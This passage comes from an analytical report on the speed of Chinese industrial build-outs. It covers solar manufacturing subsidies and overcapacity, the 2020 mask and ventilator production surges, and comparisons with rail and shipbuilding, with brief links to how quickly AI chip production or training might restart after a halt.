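This is the basis for the estimate that city subsidies account for 40 to 50% of the national change. The shares for innovation and revenue are fractions of the 2020 level. As fractions of the growth since 2006, they would be about 53% and 46%, which hardly changes the conclusion. The price estimate is weaker because the model leaves much of the decline in prices unexplained. Prices fall by half in the model, but the world price of panels fell by 91% between 2004 and 2019.

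Even without subsidies, the industry in the model nearly quadruples, mainly because demand for energy rises in China and abroad. A country rebuilding an industry under sanctions could not count on the foreign demand.

The estimated benefit to China was $1.65 per dollar of subsidy, or $3.24 including avoided carbon emissions. The $1.65 measures extra revenue, not profit. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues justify this by noting that solar firms spend most of their revenue inside China, on wages, machinery and materials. But some of those workers and machines would have found other uses, so the measure is generous. The data also end in 2020, before the heavy losses of recent years.

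Innovation subsidies perform best in the model. It predicts that, for the same total cost, a scheme that paid every solar firm enough to innovate would have returned $5.24 per dollar, because other firms learn from each innovation. No Chinese city tried this policy, since every city with an innovation subsidy also subsidised production. The prediction depends heavily on how easily knowledge spreads. When the researchers halved that effect, the gain to electricity consumers fell from 52% to 27%. They expect subsidies to achieve less in mature industries such as shipbuilding, where firms have less left to learn, and name semiconductors as an industry to study next.

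### Central plan or local initiative

People often attribute China's solar industry to a plan made in Beijing, and some evidence supports this. The central government named solar a strategic sector in its 2001–2005 five-year plan, funded research and owned the banks that lent to the manufacturers. CSIS describes a three-layer system today, in which Beijing sets the strategy, the provinces add land, tax breaks and their own funds, and banks and leading companies supply capital and technology.

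Nahm disagrees, arguing that local governments and private founders built up the industry for almost ten years with little guidance from the central government. When Beijing intervened, it was mostly reacting to problems that local investment had caused, first the loss of export markets and then the excess capacity. In wind power, by contrast, the central government began to support a domestic market in 1997, and state-owned companies often led its development.

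Beijing's failures are good evidence for Nahm's view. Its plan for 2011–2015 was for the industry to consolidate into three to five large companies, but local governments kept arranging loans for their own manufacturers because they would have lost jobs and tax revenue if factories closed. Beijing had to rescue the industry in 2013 and was fighting excess capacity again ten years later. It probably wouldn't have needed to do either if it had fully controlled the industry.

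The local account explains the early growth better, while the central government did more to sustain the industry once exports fell. Local choice was not necessarily an advantage, since in the model of Banares-Sanchez and colleagues, a uniform national subsidy with the same total cost would have produced almost the same benefits as the varying subsidies that cities chose. Competition between cities did produce many companies, and so many chances to find a manufacturer that could succeed. An order from Beijing to restart AI training could draw on a similar group of companies only if they already existed.

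### More factories than the world needs

Capacity is what plants could make in a year, output is what they actually make, and utilisation is output divided by capacity. Mistaking capacity for output can make China's solar industry appear to produce about twice as much as it does.

At the end of 2024, the world's factories could make 1,405 GW of solar modules a year, and 83% of that capacity, or about 1,170 GW, was in China, according to figures from an International Energy Agency (IEA) research programme in pv magazine's *Thirty-five countries now operate GW-scale annual PV markets* (2025). Chinascope's *China's Solar Industry Battles Severe Overcapacity Amid Calls for Structural Reform* puts China's capacity alone at about 1,400 GW, against world demand of 700 GW. The 1,400 GW may actually be the world total, since the two figures are so close.

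For output, Jiemian's *China's solar industry enters a deeper adjustment* gives industry association data for the first ten months of 2025. Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Industry Is Risking New Shortage* supplies the capacity for polysilicon. Scaling ten months up to a full year gives a rough utilisation rate:

| Product | Chinese capacity, end of 2024 | Output, January–October 2025 | Output at a yearly rate | Utilisation |
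|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 3.25 million tonnes | 1.11 million tonnes | 1.33 million tonnes | 41% |
| Modules | about 1,170 GW | 514 GW | about 617 GW | 53% |

True utilisation was probably lower, because companies kept adding capacity during 2025. Caixin Global (2026) put industry utilisation at 40 to 50% in 2025 and about 40 to 60% in July 2026.

An industry with half its plants idle could raise output quickly if it had buyers and materials. Such a surge would show how fast China can restart factories, but would be little evidence of how fast it can build new ones. The comparison would apply to AI chips only if a halt had left working chip factories idle.

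Prices have fallen along with utilisation. Module prices halved in 2023 and fell by another quarter in 2024. Polysilicon fell from 230,000 yuan a tonne to 65,000 in 2023, and by July 2026 it sold for 30,000 to 32,000 yuan, less than it cost on average to make. The five largest solar companies cut their workforce by more than 30% in 2024, and over 40 smaller firms went bankrupt, left the market or sold themselves to competitors.

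Demand in China has also dropped. Caixin Global reported in July that new installations fell by 66% in the first half of 2026, to 72.1 GW, although the first half of 2025 had been unusually strong. Module output fell by 35.1% and polysilicon output by 9.8%.

Six of the biggest manufacturers lost a combined total of about 25 billion yuan ($3.7 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese PV Firms Show Signs of Improvement* (2026). Tongwei lost the most, nearly 6.8 billion yuan. Five of the six reduced their losses between the second and third quarters, but five had debts worth more than 75% of their assets. The IEA found in November that more than 90% of China's major solar manufacturers were reporting net losses, according to *Over 90% of China's solar supply chain is reporting losses, says IEA* (2026).

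The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, blames subsidies for much of this. In *Subsidies and the Solar Panel Industry* (2026), it estimates that solar manufacturers worldwide received subsidies worth nearly 3.2% of their revenue between 2005 and 2024. This was the highest share among 15 industries, which averaged 0.9%. Chinese producers received the most, and the OECD argues that this support let them keep investing regardless of demand, especially between 2019 and 2024.

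Estimates of how much support solar manufacturers received depend partly on how cheap loans are counted. In a broader OECD report of June 2026, loans at below-market rates made up about two-thirds of the estimated subsidies to Chinese firms. The Chinese economist Guo objects that the OECD's benchmark, China's Loan Prime Rate, is itself a market rate. Caixin Global's account of the dispute reports that 48.8% of all loans in China carried a lower rate in March 2026. If Guo is right, some of what the OECD counts as subsidy was ordinary lending. The dispute doesn't change how much factory capacity sits idle, and a loan for a plant with no buyers is a bad loan even at a market rate.

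### Trying to shrink the industry

Since 2025 Beijing has tried to reduce production as part of a campaign against "involution", its term for ruinous competition. Polysilicon has been the main target. In mid-2025 producers were discussing a plan to buy up and close about a third of the industry's capacity for a reported 50 billion yuan, according to PV Tech's *Chinese polysilicon producers to shut down one-third of production capacity, reports say*. It was unclear who would pay, because most of the buyers were losing money. In December the companies set up a joint platform for the purchases with only 3 billion yuan of capital. A month later, China's antitrust regulator stopped the plan because it feared a monopoly.

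In July 2026, after ordering energy inspections at 41 polysilicon companies, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) joined other agencies in issuing three mandatory standards. These take effect on 1 January 2027. Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) explains that the tighter energy limits and common rules for calculating costs are meant to push out inefficient plants and help regulators identify sales below cost. In August eight large polysilicon producers promised not to sell below the new cost benchmark (Zhang, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*, 2026). They met again in Hangzhou on 11 October to discuss cutting output.

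Each producer wants the others to cut production first. Daqo, a large Chinese polysilicon maker, lost about 2 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026 but still produced 72.5% more than a year earlier, according to *硅料首份三季报出炉* (陆, 2026). Many newer companies have rich parent groups that can cover their losses for a long time.

Output began to fall in the autumn. Producers made about 120,400 tonnes of polysilicon in September and planned about 105,000 for October, which would use about 39% of the capacity in place at the end of 2024. The industry association expected further cuts in November. Unsold stocks had reached about 522,000 tonnes by the end of July, equal to about five months of production at October's planned rate.

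Few of the idle plants have closed for good. One of the five largest producers said much of the suspended polysilicon capacity was "dormant" and not permanently retired, according to *SNEC 2026* by the price-reporting agency OPIS. Owners can restart these plants if prices recover, which is one reason prices have stayed so low.

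## Masks and ventilators in 2020

China's fastest build-out was in masks. By the official count, daily output rose twelvefold during February 2020, at the height of the country's first Covid-19 outbreak. Here too, part of the increase came from restarting idle plants, because many factories were still closed for a holiday when the month began. The government wanted ventilators, which help patients with failing lungs breathe, just as urgently, and their makers also worked around the clock. Yet by late March China could make only about 2,200 a week of the kind the sickest patients need, and officials said openly that it could not supply the world.

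The same government backed production of both masks and ventilators during the same emergency, so most of the difference in speed should come from the products and the industries that make them.

### What goes into a mask

A surgical mask has at least three layers. The inner one absorbs moisture from the mouth, the outer one keeps splashes out, and a filter of melt-blown fabric sits between them. Factories make this fabric by melting polypropylene, a cheap and common plastic, and blowing it into very fine fibres that settle in a random tangle. The fibres carry an electric charge, which attracts small particles as air passes through. An assembly line then welds the layers together with ultrasound, adds a metal nose strip and attaches the ear loops. According to the OECD's *The face mask global value chain in the COVID‑19 outbreak*, a typical automated line makes between 35 and 200 masks a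 minute and the best make about 1,000. N95 masks fit more tightly and stop smaller airborne particles. They need a better filter and a stiffened layer, which a machine shapes under heat and pressure.

Other manufacturers could take up mask assembly fairly easily because it uses ultrasonic welding, which is already common in carmaking and many other industries. Making melt-blown fabric was much harder because the machinery is expensive and few companies had it. Firms that switched to masks in 2020 often bought the fabric and did only the welding themselves.

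### The measures in order

Many factory workers had gone home for Lunar New Year, on 25 January, when the epidemic took hold. In an urgent notice on 29 January, the General Office of the State Council (2020) told every province to get local makers of N95 masks, protective suits, goggles and a few other supplies back to work at once, and to help them find staff, equipment, materials and money. A central supplies group took charge of distributing these goods, and local governments could not keep any. The group also posted officials in the most important factories, and companies had to report their capacity, output and stocks.

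Workers came back gradually. Mask makers had restored 60% of their capacity by 2 February, according to Xinhua's *Mask production in China resumes 60% capacity* (2020). By 7 February, nine days after the notice, the figure was still only 73% for masks in general and 87% for medical masks, according to Ouyang's *Government works to increase access to medical supplies* (2020).

Recalling workers could only bring output back to normal, and China needed far more than that. Many companies worried about later overcapacity, so in early February Lian Weiliang of the NDRC promised that the government would buy and stockpile any surplus after the epidemic, according to the transcript of the *SCIO briefing on the provision of key medical supplies and daily necessities* (2020). On 9 February the NDRC, the finance ministry and MIIT gave a formal purchase guarantee. It covered masks, protective suits,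 goggles, test kits and their raw materials (Xinhua, *China moves further to boost medical supplies production*, 2020), so a fabric maker could expand with the same assurance as a mask maker.

The state was already the industry's main customer. The OECD reports that all mask orders in January and February went to the government, and calls this a form of compulsory purchase. By the end of March, a special programme had also lent more than 200 billion yuan to over 5,000 companies important to epidemic control, at a low effective interest rate of about 1.27%, according to a briefing transcript from China's State Council (2020).

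Because demand, prices and credit also encouraged production, we can't tell from the output figures how much the guarantee added. It may not have cost the government much, because foreign buyers took much of the surplus that manufacturers had feared. China exported 3.86 billion masks between 1 March and 4 April, according to Xinhua's *China expands medical supply output, export* (2020). That is 110 million a day, nearly as many as its factories were making at the end of February.

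Factories in other industries then converted to masks. Xinhua's *China's daily mask output exceeds 110 million units* (2020) reports that a maker of nappies and sanitary towels in Guangdong switched one of its lines to medical masks and could make 1.4 million a day running nonstop. The carmaker BYD and Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, were among several companies that each passed a million a day. The data firm Tianyancha estimated that more than 10,000 Chinese companies had added masks, protective suits, thermometers or similar goods to their products within two months, according to The Economist's *Chinese companies rush to produce anti-covid kit* (2020). Conversion was easier because the outbreak had weakened demand for other goods and left factories with spare workers. A consultant at Bain also told the magazine that making masks was "not awfully complicated".

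Pressure on state-owned companies increased on 16 February, when their regulator urged those under the central government to deliver masks and suits on time, "as in wartime mode" (Zhong, 2020, *State assets regulator urges fast delivery of crucial medical materials*). These companies' own mask production remained small. By 25 April they were making 7.41 million surgical masks a day, according to China Daily, or about 6% of what the whole country had made on 29 February.

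State firms were more useful when a missing machine or material held up everyone else. Medical protective suits, for example, need a sealing strip over their seams, and the machines that apply it came mostly from small companies whose employees were on holiday. A second briefing transcript from China's State Council (2020) lists the sources of the extra machines as of 3 March. State-owned engineering, arms and shipbuilding groups had designed and built about 360 in half a month, and the established makers had produced about 1,200. Nearly 2,000 more, over half of the additional machines, were already in factories that made raincoats, outdoor jackets and tents. Their owners either switched to making protective suits or passed the machines on to suit makers.

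### Restarted lines and new lines

The best-known mask figures come from the NDRC. Ouyang (2020), in *Manufacturing of masks crosses 100m units*, reports that output reached 116 million a day on 29 February, 12 times the level of 1 February, while capacity reached 110 million, 5.2 times the earlier level. Dividing by these multiples gives the starting point, an output of about 9.7 million masks and a capacity of about 21 million. Utilisation was therefore about 46% at the beginning of the month and 105% at the end. The twelvefold rise splits into two factors:

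growth in output = growth in capacity × growth in utilisation

12 ≈ 5.2 × 2.3

Output can exceed stated capacity if factories run more shifts than the capacity figure is based on. The two counts may also have covered slightly different groups of factories.

The second factor, 2.3, comes from restarting existing lines and running them harder. It more than doubles the multiple but accounts for few of the additional masks. Running the old lines at full capacity would have added about 11 million a day. New and converted lines, which had not been making masks on 1 February, added about 89 million, or about five-sixths of the increase. The remaining 6 million came from running above nominal capacity. At 100 masks a minute, a line running nonstop makes 144,000 a day, so an extra 89 million would take roughly 620 such lines.

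Before the epidemic, China made about 20 million masks a day, half the world's output. Production rose almost sixfold from that level, which is a fairer baseline than output during the holiday. Growth measured from the holiday is higher because it includes restarting idle lines. As with idle solar factories, that extra growth is relevant to AI only if a halt leaves many chips idle.

Most of the increase came late in the month. Ouyang (2020), in *Daily supply of face masks continues surge*, gives the figure for 22 February, and Xinhua's *China's daily mask output exceeds 70 million units* (2020) the figures for 25 February:

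| Date in 2020 | Output per day | Capacity per day |
|---|---|---|
| Before the epidemic | about 20 million | – |
| 1 February (calculated) | 9.7 million | 21 million |
| 22 February | 54.8 million | – |
| 25 February | 76 million | 72 million |
| 29 February | 116 million | 110 million |

Output more than doubled in the final week, and capacity grew by 38 million masks a day in four days. New machines may have started up at the same time, about three weeks after the first promise to buy surplus masks. Some of the increase could also come from factories that were already producing but had only just been added to the official count.

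Even 116 million masks a day fell well short of what China could have used. The OECD cites an estimate that health, manufacturing and transport workers alone needed 240 million a day, and says Chinese output may have reached 200 million by the end of March. *Mask production continues ramp-up* (Ouyang, 2020) reports that in late February an NDRC official called it unrealistic to offer as many masks as people wanted and asked the public to waste fewer.

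### Conflicting figures for early February

The twelvefold rise is measured from output on 1 February, and the official figures for the days around it do not agree. MIIT said on 2 February that output had passed 10 million masks a day. The NDRC counted 14.8 million on 3 February in 22 provinces, 3.1% more than the day before, according to Xinhua's *China coordinates resources to ensure mask supplies amid epidemic outbreak* (2020). That puts 2 February at about 14.4 million, almost 50% more than the 9.7 million calculated for 1 February. Either many workers returned to the factories overnight or, more likely, the two figures cover different factories. If the base is 14.4 million, output rose eightfold by the end of the month.

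N95 masks have an even less certain baseline. Their output on 29 February was 1.66 million a day. The early figures include MIIT's own count and two that follow from multiples the NDRC published later in the month, one of them in Xinhua's *China's N95 masks daily output tops 1.07m pieces* (2020):

| Origin of the early figure | N95 masks per day | Growth by 29 February |
|---|---|---|
| MIIT, announced on 2 February | 600,000 | 2.8 times |
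| NDRC, for 1 February (1.07 million ÷ 4.7) | 228,000 | 7.3 times |
| NDRC, for 2 February (919,000 ÷ 8.6) | 107,000 | 15.5 times |

A change of definition is a more plausible explanation for the gap between the two NDRC figures than output halving overnight during a national campaign to raise it. Factories make N95 masks for industrial dust as well as for hospitals, and MIIT may have counted both kinds while the NDRC counted only medical ones. None of the three multiples is safe to quote alone. The later figures are more useful, and show that N95 capacity rose from 1.96 million a day at the end of February to over 3.4 million on 5 April, an increase of about 70% in five weeks. Growth in ordinary masks had been much faster in February.

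### The fabric shortage

Mask makers with new assembly lines were soon competing for melt-blown fabric, which forms a mask's filter. The fabric's price rose from 18,000 yuan a tonne to over 700,000 yuan, according to Yicai Global. A medical mask contains roughly a gram of it, so the cost of the filter rose from less than 0.02 yuan to about 0.70 yuan. The masks China exported in March sold for an average of 2 yuan each.

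The government turned to Sinopec, the state-owned oil company, which already produced the plastic for the fabric. Sinopec launched its plan on 24 February. Its first line started at a plant in Beijing on 6 March, after 12 days of work and two days ahead of schedule, according to Textile World's *Sinopec Puts Its First Meltblown Nonwoven Fabric Line Into Production* (2020). Sinopec saved time by installing the equipment in a converted warehouse.

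The remaining lines took much longer. Only three had started by 30 March, as Yicai Global's *China's Sinopec Kicks Off Third Face Mask Fabric Unit* reports, and the sixteenth started on 9 May. The whole project took 76 days and cost 300 million yuan ($42 million), according to CGTN's *Sinopec builds up world's largest mask material production base*. The 12-day figure is for a single production line in an existing building, with the government's full support, so it is weak evidence of how quickly Sinopec could build enough lines for a whole industry.

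Sinopec also can't have caused the February surge, because China reached 116 million masks a day a week before Sinopec's first line started. If every mask had contained a gram of melt-blown fabric, that output would have needed 116 tonnes a day. A week later the central government's firms had a combined capacity of 26 tonnes, according to Xinhua's *China's central SOEs rev up production of meltblown, non-woven fabric* (2020). Most of the fabric must have come from other producers. The OECD mentions a plan to raise output at 103 companies, and some mask makers presumably had stocks.

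Many masks probably also contained less of the fabric, or a poorer grade of it. Only about 30 million of the 76 million masks China made on 25 February were medical masks.

State firms contributed more in the spring. Xinhua's *China's central SOEs expect big rise in output of mask fabrics* (2020) reports that they expected to make over 70 tonnes of mask fabric a day in April, with 20 new lines at full capacity. Sinopec's final capacity, including its joint ventures, was 37 tonnes a day, enough for about 37 million medical masks.

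### Faulty exports

After exports resumed in March, buyers in several countries reported substandard Chinese masks and test kits, and Beijing responded with stricter export rules. At a briefing on 5 April (China's State Council, 2020), the commerce ministry official Jiang Fan blamed some of the complaints on different national standards and incorrect use. In the Dutch case, he said, China had exported non-medical masks and somebody had passed them on to hospitals. Jiang was speaking for the exporting government, which had an interest in defending the products.

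Other officials at the same briefing acknowledged a problem with certification. The market regulator had just begun a campaign against forged and purchased certificates, including ones that falsely showed compliance with European rules. From 1 April, exporters of medical masks, protective suits, test kits, ventilators and infrared thermometers had to declare that their products were registered as medical devices in China and met the importing country's standards. Just over 2,000 manufacturers held such a registration, far fewer than the 10,000 or more companies that Tianyancha had counted, although its estimate covers a wider range of goods.

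The drug regulator had tested 8,069 batches of medical products by the end of March and described their overall quality as satisfactory. It did not give a failure rate, so nobody can correct the output figures for masks that did not work. The number of masks made is therefore an upper limit on the number of usable masks, and the gap was probably widest among companies that had never made medical products before.

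### Two kinds of ventilator

A non-invasive ventilator assists breathing by pushing air through a mask. An invasive ventilator pushes air through a tube in the windpipe and can take over breathing completely. Because doctors use it when a mask is no longer enough, it needs much more precise control, and a fault can kill the patient.

Counting both kinds of ventilator together makes them look as easy to scale up as masks. China produced about 15,000 ventilators in February 2020, as many as in all of 2019, according to *Pandemic breathes new life into medical business* (Chai, 2020). *China geared up to meet surging global demand of ventilators* (Yang, 2020) reports that one company, BMC Medical, raised its daily capacity from between 200 and 300 in early February to 1,200 in April.

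By 29 March the main manufacturers had supplied over 27,000 ventilators within China since the start of the outbreak. Only a little over 3,000 were invasive, and the rest were the simpler, non-invasive kind. The manufacturers had exported another 1,700 invasive machines in the ten days after 19 March. The eight producers whose main invasive models had European certification could together make about 2,200 a week.

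That figure is a capacity, and MIIT officials said in April that it assumed a sufficient supply of key parts. The 1,700 machines exported in ten days correspond to about 1,200 a week, little more than half the stated capacity, though other machines may have gone to Chinese hospitals or into stock. No figure is available for weekly output of invasive machines before the epidemic, so their growth can't be compared directly with the sixfold rise in masks.

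Foreign manufacturers struggled as well. Miller and Pollina (2020) report in *Coronavirus is causing a shortage of ventilators* that the Swiss company Hamilton, one of the largest manufacturers, planned to make 21,000 ventilators in 2020, up from 15,000 the year before. Getinge in Sweden planned a 60% increase. Siare, a small Italian company, hoped to triple its monthly output with the help of 25 army technicians. The gap between countries was wider for masks. According to the OECD, France tripled its production, while China's grew about tenfold by the end of March. China's advantage was therefore largest in a product that many of its factories could learn to make within weeks.

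### A thousand parts, some of them from Europe

The government used much the same methods with ventilator makers as with mask makers. Mindray, a large medical equipment company in Shenzhen, called its key technical staff back from holiday on 26 January. Officials in several provinces then helped its 853 Chinese suppliers to reopen, and 794 of them did. Beijing Aeonmed, another leading manufacturer, had been running its factory day and night since 20 January, with research staff on the production line, according to BloombergQuint's *China's Factories Work 24/7 to Build Ventilators for Milan, New York*.

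A ventilator has more than a thousand parts, and the Chinese government had no authority over the companies that made some of the most important ones. Turbines and sensors came mainly from Europe, according to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*. Aeonmed bought valves and turbines from Switzerland, the United States and the Netherlands. Its purchasing director told Miller and Pollina that the company was calling foreign suppliers every day and that production of some models would suffer severely if the parts came late. Those suppliers were also short of basic parts, and Aeonmed helped them find Chinese substitutes.

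Replacing the specialised components was harder. Li Kai, an Aeonmed manager, explained in Caixin's *Export Backlogs Grow for Chinese Ventilator-Makers* (2020) that these parts have to meet very exact specifications, take a long time to develop and usually come from only a few manufacturers. A factory can't finish a ventilator without its valve, even if it has every other part. The authorities in Beijing cut the time for an import permit from a week to a day, but this helped only when a supplier had parts to send and an aircraft could carry them.

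Foreign companies faced the same obstacle. Romanian authorities stopped a shipment of hoses from Hamilton's own factory in Romania and released it only after Swiss diplomats intervened.

Aeonmed still hoped to raise its capacity for foreign customers from about 1,500 ventilators in March to 4,000 in April. It apparently had room to expand assembly if the parts arrived.

MIIT was less hopeful about converting other factories. Caixin's *China Can't Make All the World's Ventilators, Industrial Ministry Says* (2020) reports that ministry official Chen Kelong said conversion could not produce a massive expansion in the short term and would be difficult even in the longer term. A market analyst whom Chai interviewed thought a car factory could meet the hygiene requirements, but saw greater obstacles in the scattered supply chains, the testing and approval of each model, and the rights to the designs.

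### One-fifth of what?

Many reports from the spring of 2020 use the figure "one-fifth" for China's ventilator supply, but they differ on whether it is a share of global capacity, output or demand. On 30 March, according to the State Council's transcript, the MIIT official Xu Kemin said the eight certified manufacturers had about one-fifth of global production capacity. Caixin reported this the next day as a fifth of the world's output, and the South China Morning Post wrote that Chinese companies could meet a fifth of demand. Caixin's article on a second briefing on 8 April used both versions, while Xinhua's account of that briefing has "less than one-fifth of global capacity".

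In the original wording, the one-fifth figure refers to world production capacity, and the arithmetic supports that reading. If 2,200 ventilators a week was a fifth, the world total was about 11,000 a week, and demand was far higher. Chinese companies alone held about 20,000 foreign orders for invasive ventilators, or nine weeks of work at full capacity, and were negotiating many more. Mindray estimated that worldwide demand was at least ten times what hospitals had (Hong and Lyu, 2020, *World ventilator demand is now 10 times what's available*). Reading the fraction as a share of demand would greatly exaggerate what China could deliver.

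In March, the figure of 2,200 machines covered only eight of China's 21 manufacturers of invasive ventilators, but in April officials gave the same number for the whole country. If the other 13 companies were also producing, China's capacity was somewhat higher than 2,200, but those companies could not sell to the European Union without EU certification.

### How much the imported parts explain

Complexity alone does not explain why production of invasive ventilators grew slowly. In the same weeks, Chinese carmakers built ambulances with negative pressure, which keeps infected air from leaking out of the patient's compartment. They did in ten days a job that normally took 30, and finished 244 vehicles by 5 February. By early March they could make over 100 a day. A car has around ten thousand parts, many more than a ventilator, but most of the suppliers were probably in China, where officials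 could reopen them. The comparison is imperfect because the carmakers were presumably adapting vans they already made.

By contrast, China had no domestic production of ECMO machines to expand. These machines add oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. When a reporter remarked in March that China could not make them, the MIIT official Luo Junjie described only purchases and transfers from other hospitals. The government sent 67 to Hubei, the province around Wuhan, including 16 that it moved from Frankfurt in 15 hours on 27 February.

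These cases fit the view that foreign parts were a serious limit on ventilators. They do not show how much faster production would have grown with enough valves and sensors, though the MIIT official Huang Libin said that China still could not have met world demand. Certification would also have slowed new producers. A company that failed to meet medical standards could sell its masks to the general public, but a hospital has no use for an unapproved invasive ventilator. The industries also started from different positions, since China already made half the world's masks, while most of its public hospitals bought ventilators from leading foreign brands.

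The Chinese government's need for the two products also differed. It had to supply masks to much of the population before people could return to work. Invasive ventilators were scarce in Wuhan for a time, but by early March officials considered the supply to Hubei basically sufficient. Most of the orders that manufacturers could not fill came from abroad. If the epidemic at home had been larger, the government might have spent much more on domestic substitutes for the missing parts.

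Aeonmed's foreign suppliers wanted to sell, but the pandemic delayed their deliveries. Those deliveries could recover as factories reopened and flights resumed, unlike deliveries of parts that a foreign government forbids its companies to export.

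## Comparing the speeds and finding what caused them

Lists of China's fast build-outs often set different kinds of figures side by side. The solar and mask figures are rates of production, per year or per day, while the usual railway figure is the total length of line built since 2003. The cases also started from very different positions:

| | High-speed rail | Solar manufacturing | Masks | Invasive ventilators |
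|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting base | Two test sections, over 500 km | A tiny export industry in 2004 | 20 million a day, half the world's output | 21 manufacturers, earlier output unknown |
| Preparation | Over ten years, four of them after the 2004 plan | About four years after the first imported production lines | None, as the industry already existed | None, as the industry already existed |
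| Growth once under way | 2,500 to 4,200 km a year | 76% a year, 2004–2013 | Twelvefold in 28 days, or sixfold from the normal level | Unknown; capacity of 2,200 a week by late March |
| Slowest input | Train technology | Buyers, after 2011 | Melt-blown fabric | Imported valves, turbines and sensors |
| Main government tool | Long-term plan and orders to state firms | City subsidies, later a home market | State purchases and a purchase guarantee | Help with reopening factories and suppliers |
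| Cost or failure | Heavy debt, 40 deaths at Wenzhou | About half of capacity idle, large losses | An unknown number of faulty masks | About 20,000 foreign orders waiting |

### Doubling times

If a quantity grows from one known level to another, its average doubling time is:

doubling time = period × ln 2 ÷ ln(final level ÷ starting level)

Solar output grew by a factor of 1.76 each year, so it doubled about every 15 months (12 × 0.693 ÷ 0.565). Mask output rose from 9.7 million a day on 1 February 2020 to 116 million on 29 February, doubling about every 8 days (28 × 0.693 ÷ 2.48).

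The 8-day doubling time is measured from an artificially low starting point, because many factories were still on holiday. Output doubled about every 12 days when measured from the normal 20 million masks a day and the government's notice of 29 January. Capacity, which leaves out the effect of restarting idle lines, also doubled about every 12 days. That is still very fast, but such growth can't last. If output had kept doubling every 8 days, China would have made about 1.8 billion masks a day by the end of March, whereas the OECD thinks output may have reached 200 million.

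Doubling times are misleading for railways because they depend on the size of the existing network, so the length opened each year is a better measure. China added an average of 2,500 km a year between 2021 and 2025, taking the network from 37,900 to 50,400 km, and the formula gives a doubling time of about 12 years. At 2,500 km a year, a network of 5,000 km would double in two years and one of 50,000 km in twenty, although the builders would be working equally fast.

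We need both measures to track AI computing power. The output of chip factories can grow by a percentage, as solar output did. But a training run depends on the stock of working chips, which grows by the number the factories add, just as a railway network grows by the length of track built.

Growth rates also leave out the wait before growth begins. The first new-generation railway opened four years after the State Council approved the 2004 plan. Breakout time starts at the decision to restart, so it would include all of a similar wait.

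### Which tools raised output

Showing that an industry would have grown less without a government tool is much harder than showing that the government used the tool while the industry grew.

The evidence is strongest for subsidies. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues found large effects by comparing cities that subsidised solar production with similar cities that did not. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about shipbuilding with a different method. Subsidies added to the solar boom but probably did not start it.

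Orders to state-owned firms clearly produced much of the railway network. Many of its lines earned too little to pay the interest on their loans, so private investors would have been very unlikely to build them. Orders contributed less to mask production. Running the existing lines at full capacity supplied only about a tenth of the additional masks, and some workers would have returned from their holiday without being ordered to. Sinopec's fabric lines, the best-known state project of the campaign, started up after the February surge.

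The purchase guarantee for masks may have mattered a great deal, but strong demand, high prices and cheap credit also encouraged production. The effect of large orders is easier to see in the railway tenders, where the prospect of winning them brought Siemens back in 2005 with lower prices and a full transfer of technology.

Plans are the hardest tool to test because they usually come with funding. The railway plan gave contractors a reason to buy expensive machinery, but state banks and provinces were financing the lines at the same time. China's shipyards met the official output targets for 2010 and 2015 several years early, also with heavy subsidies. Beijing failed where it planned against the interests of those who controlled the money, as when it tried to merge the solar industry into three to five companies. A plan probably adds speed when it settles who will pay and for how long.

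### Local governments and competition

*Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) gives the broadest picture of who makes these policies. Fang, Li and Lu used language models, mainly Google's Gemini, to read 3 million government documents from 2000 to 2022 and pick out those that favoured or restrained particular industries to change the long-term structure of the economy.

| Level of government | Industrial policy documents | Share |
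|---|---|---|
| Central | 101,250 | 13.2% |
| Provincial | 344,321 | 44.8% |
| City | 295,698 | 38.5% |
| County and township | 27,118 | 3.5% |

About 87% of the 768,387 documents came from below the central level, though Banares-Sanchez and colleagues cite the same study for a figure of 84%. Cities offered subsidies in 48% of their documents, compared with 25% of the central ones.

A count of documents does not measure influence, since one decision by the State Council can matter more than a thousand city notices. The study also excludes responses to short-term shocks such as the pandemic, so its findings don't apply to mask production.

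Competition between these local governments, which many people credit for China's speed, multiplied the number of solar factories, but the evidence that it raised national output is weak. Fang and colleagues ranked cities by how early they began to support each industry. Among existing firms, local support was associated with about 1% more revenue in the earliest cities and about 10% less in the latest. Late adopters tended to choose industries in which they had no particular strength, and too many cities often backed the same one. The railways grew quickly with little competition of this kind.

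China's policymaking has also changed since the solar boom. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) traced 115,679 policies through 3.7 million documents and found that policymaking has become much more centralised since 2013. Officials used to advance by inventing policies, but now they advance by strictly enforcing Beijing's. The researchers found that industrial policies imposed from above suit local conditions less well and produce less growth. They also found that rivalry between local officials distorts policy, but they estimate that centralisation has done more harm than good overall. For AI, tighter control could make it easier to concentrate scarce chips and staff in one project, but it would make a solar-style burst of local initiatives less likely.

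### The problem of remembered successes

People cite railways, solar panels and masks because those build-outs succeeded. In a list of only successes, every tool the government used will appear to have worked.

The same bias can affect statistics. Fang and colleagues show that cities tend to support industries in which they are already strong, and that the number of new firms starts to rise a year before a supportive policy appears. They suggest that founders may expect the policy. Another explanation is that cities back industries that have already begun to grow.

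Their data do have the advantage of including forgotten industries. Across all the industries in the data, cities that targeted an industry early gained about 7% more new firms in it per year. Support raised productivity only briefly. By comparison, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues' estimate for solar production subsidies implies about 46% more solar firms. The two measures differ, and many of the policies in the larger study offered no subsidy, but solar still looks exceptional.

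Shipbuilding and the C919 airliner received similar backing, and neither fits the usual story of success.

### Shipbuilding: a larger share at a high price

China made less than 10% of the world's ships around 2000. It named shipbuilding a strategic industry in its five-year plan for 2006–2010, and by 2009 it was the largest producer. During the boom, more than 30 new shipyards opened each year, compared with one or two in Japan and in South Korea.

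Most of the subsidies were hidden, so Barwick and colleagues inferred them from the shipyards' behaviour. If a yard builds more ships than the market price and its known costs would justify, its true costs must be lower. The researchers estimated these costs before and after the policy began in 2006 and treated the fall as subsidy. Some of the fall could have had other causes, but the researchers got similar estimates when they used Japanese and South Korean yards as a comparison.

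They put the total for 2006–2013 at 624 billion yuan ($91 billion), nearly half the industry's revenue in those years. They then simulated the industry up to 2050, with and without each type of subsidy, and calculated how much extra profit Chinese yards would earn per yuan of support:

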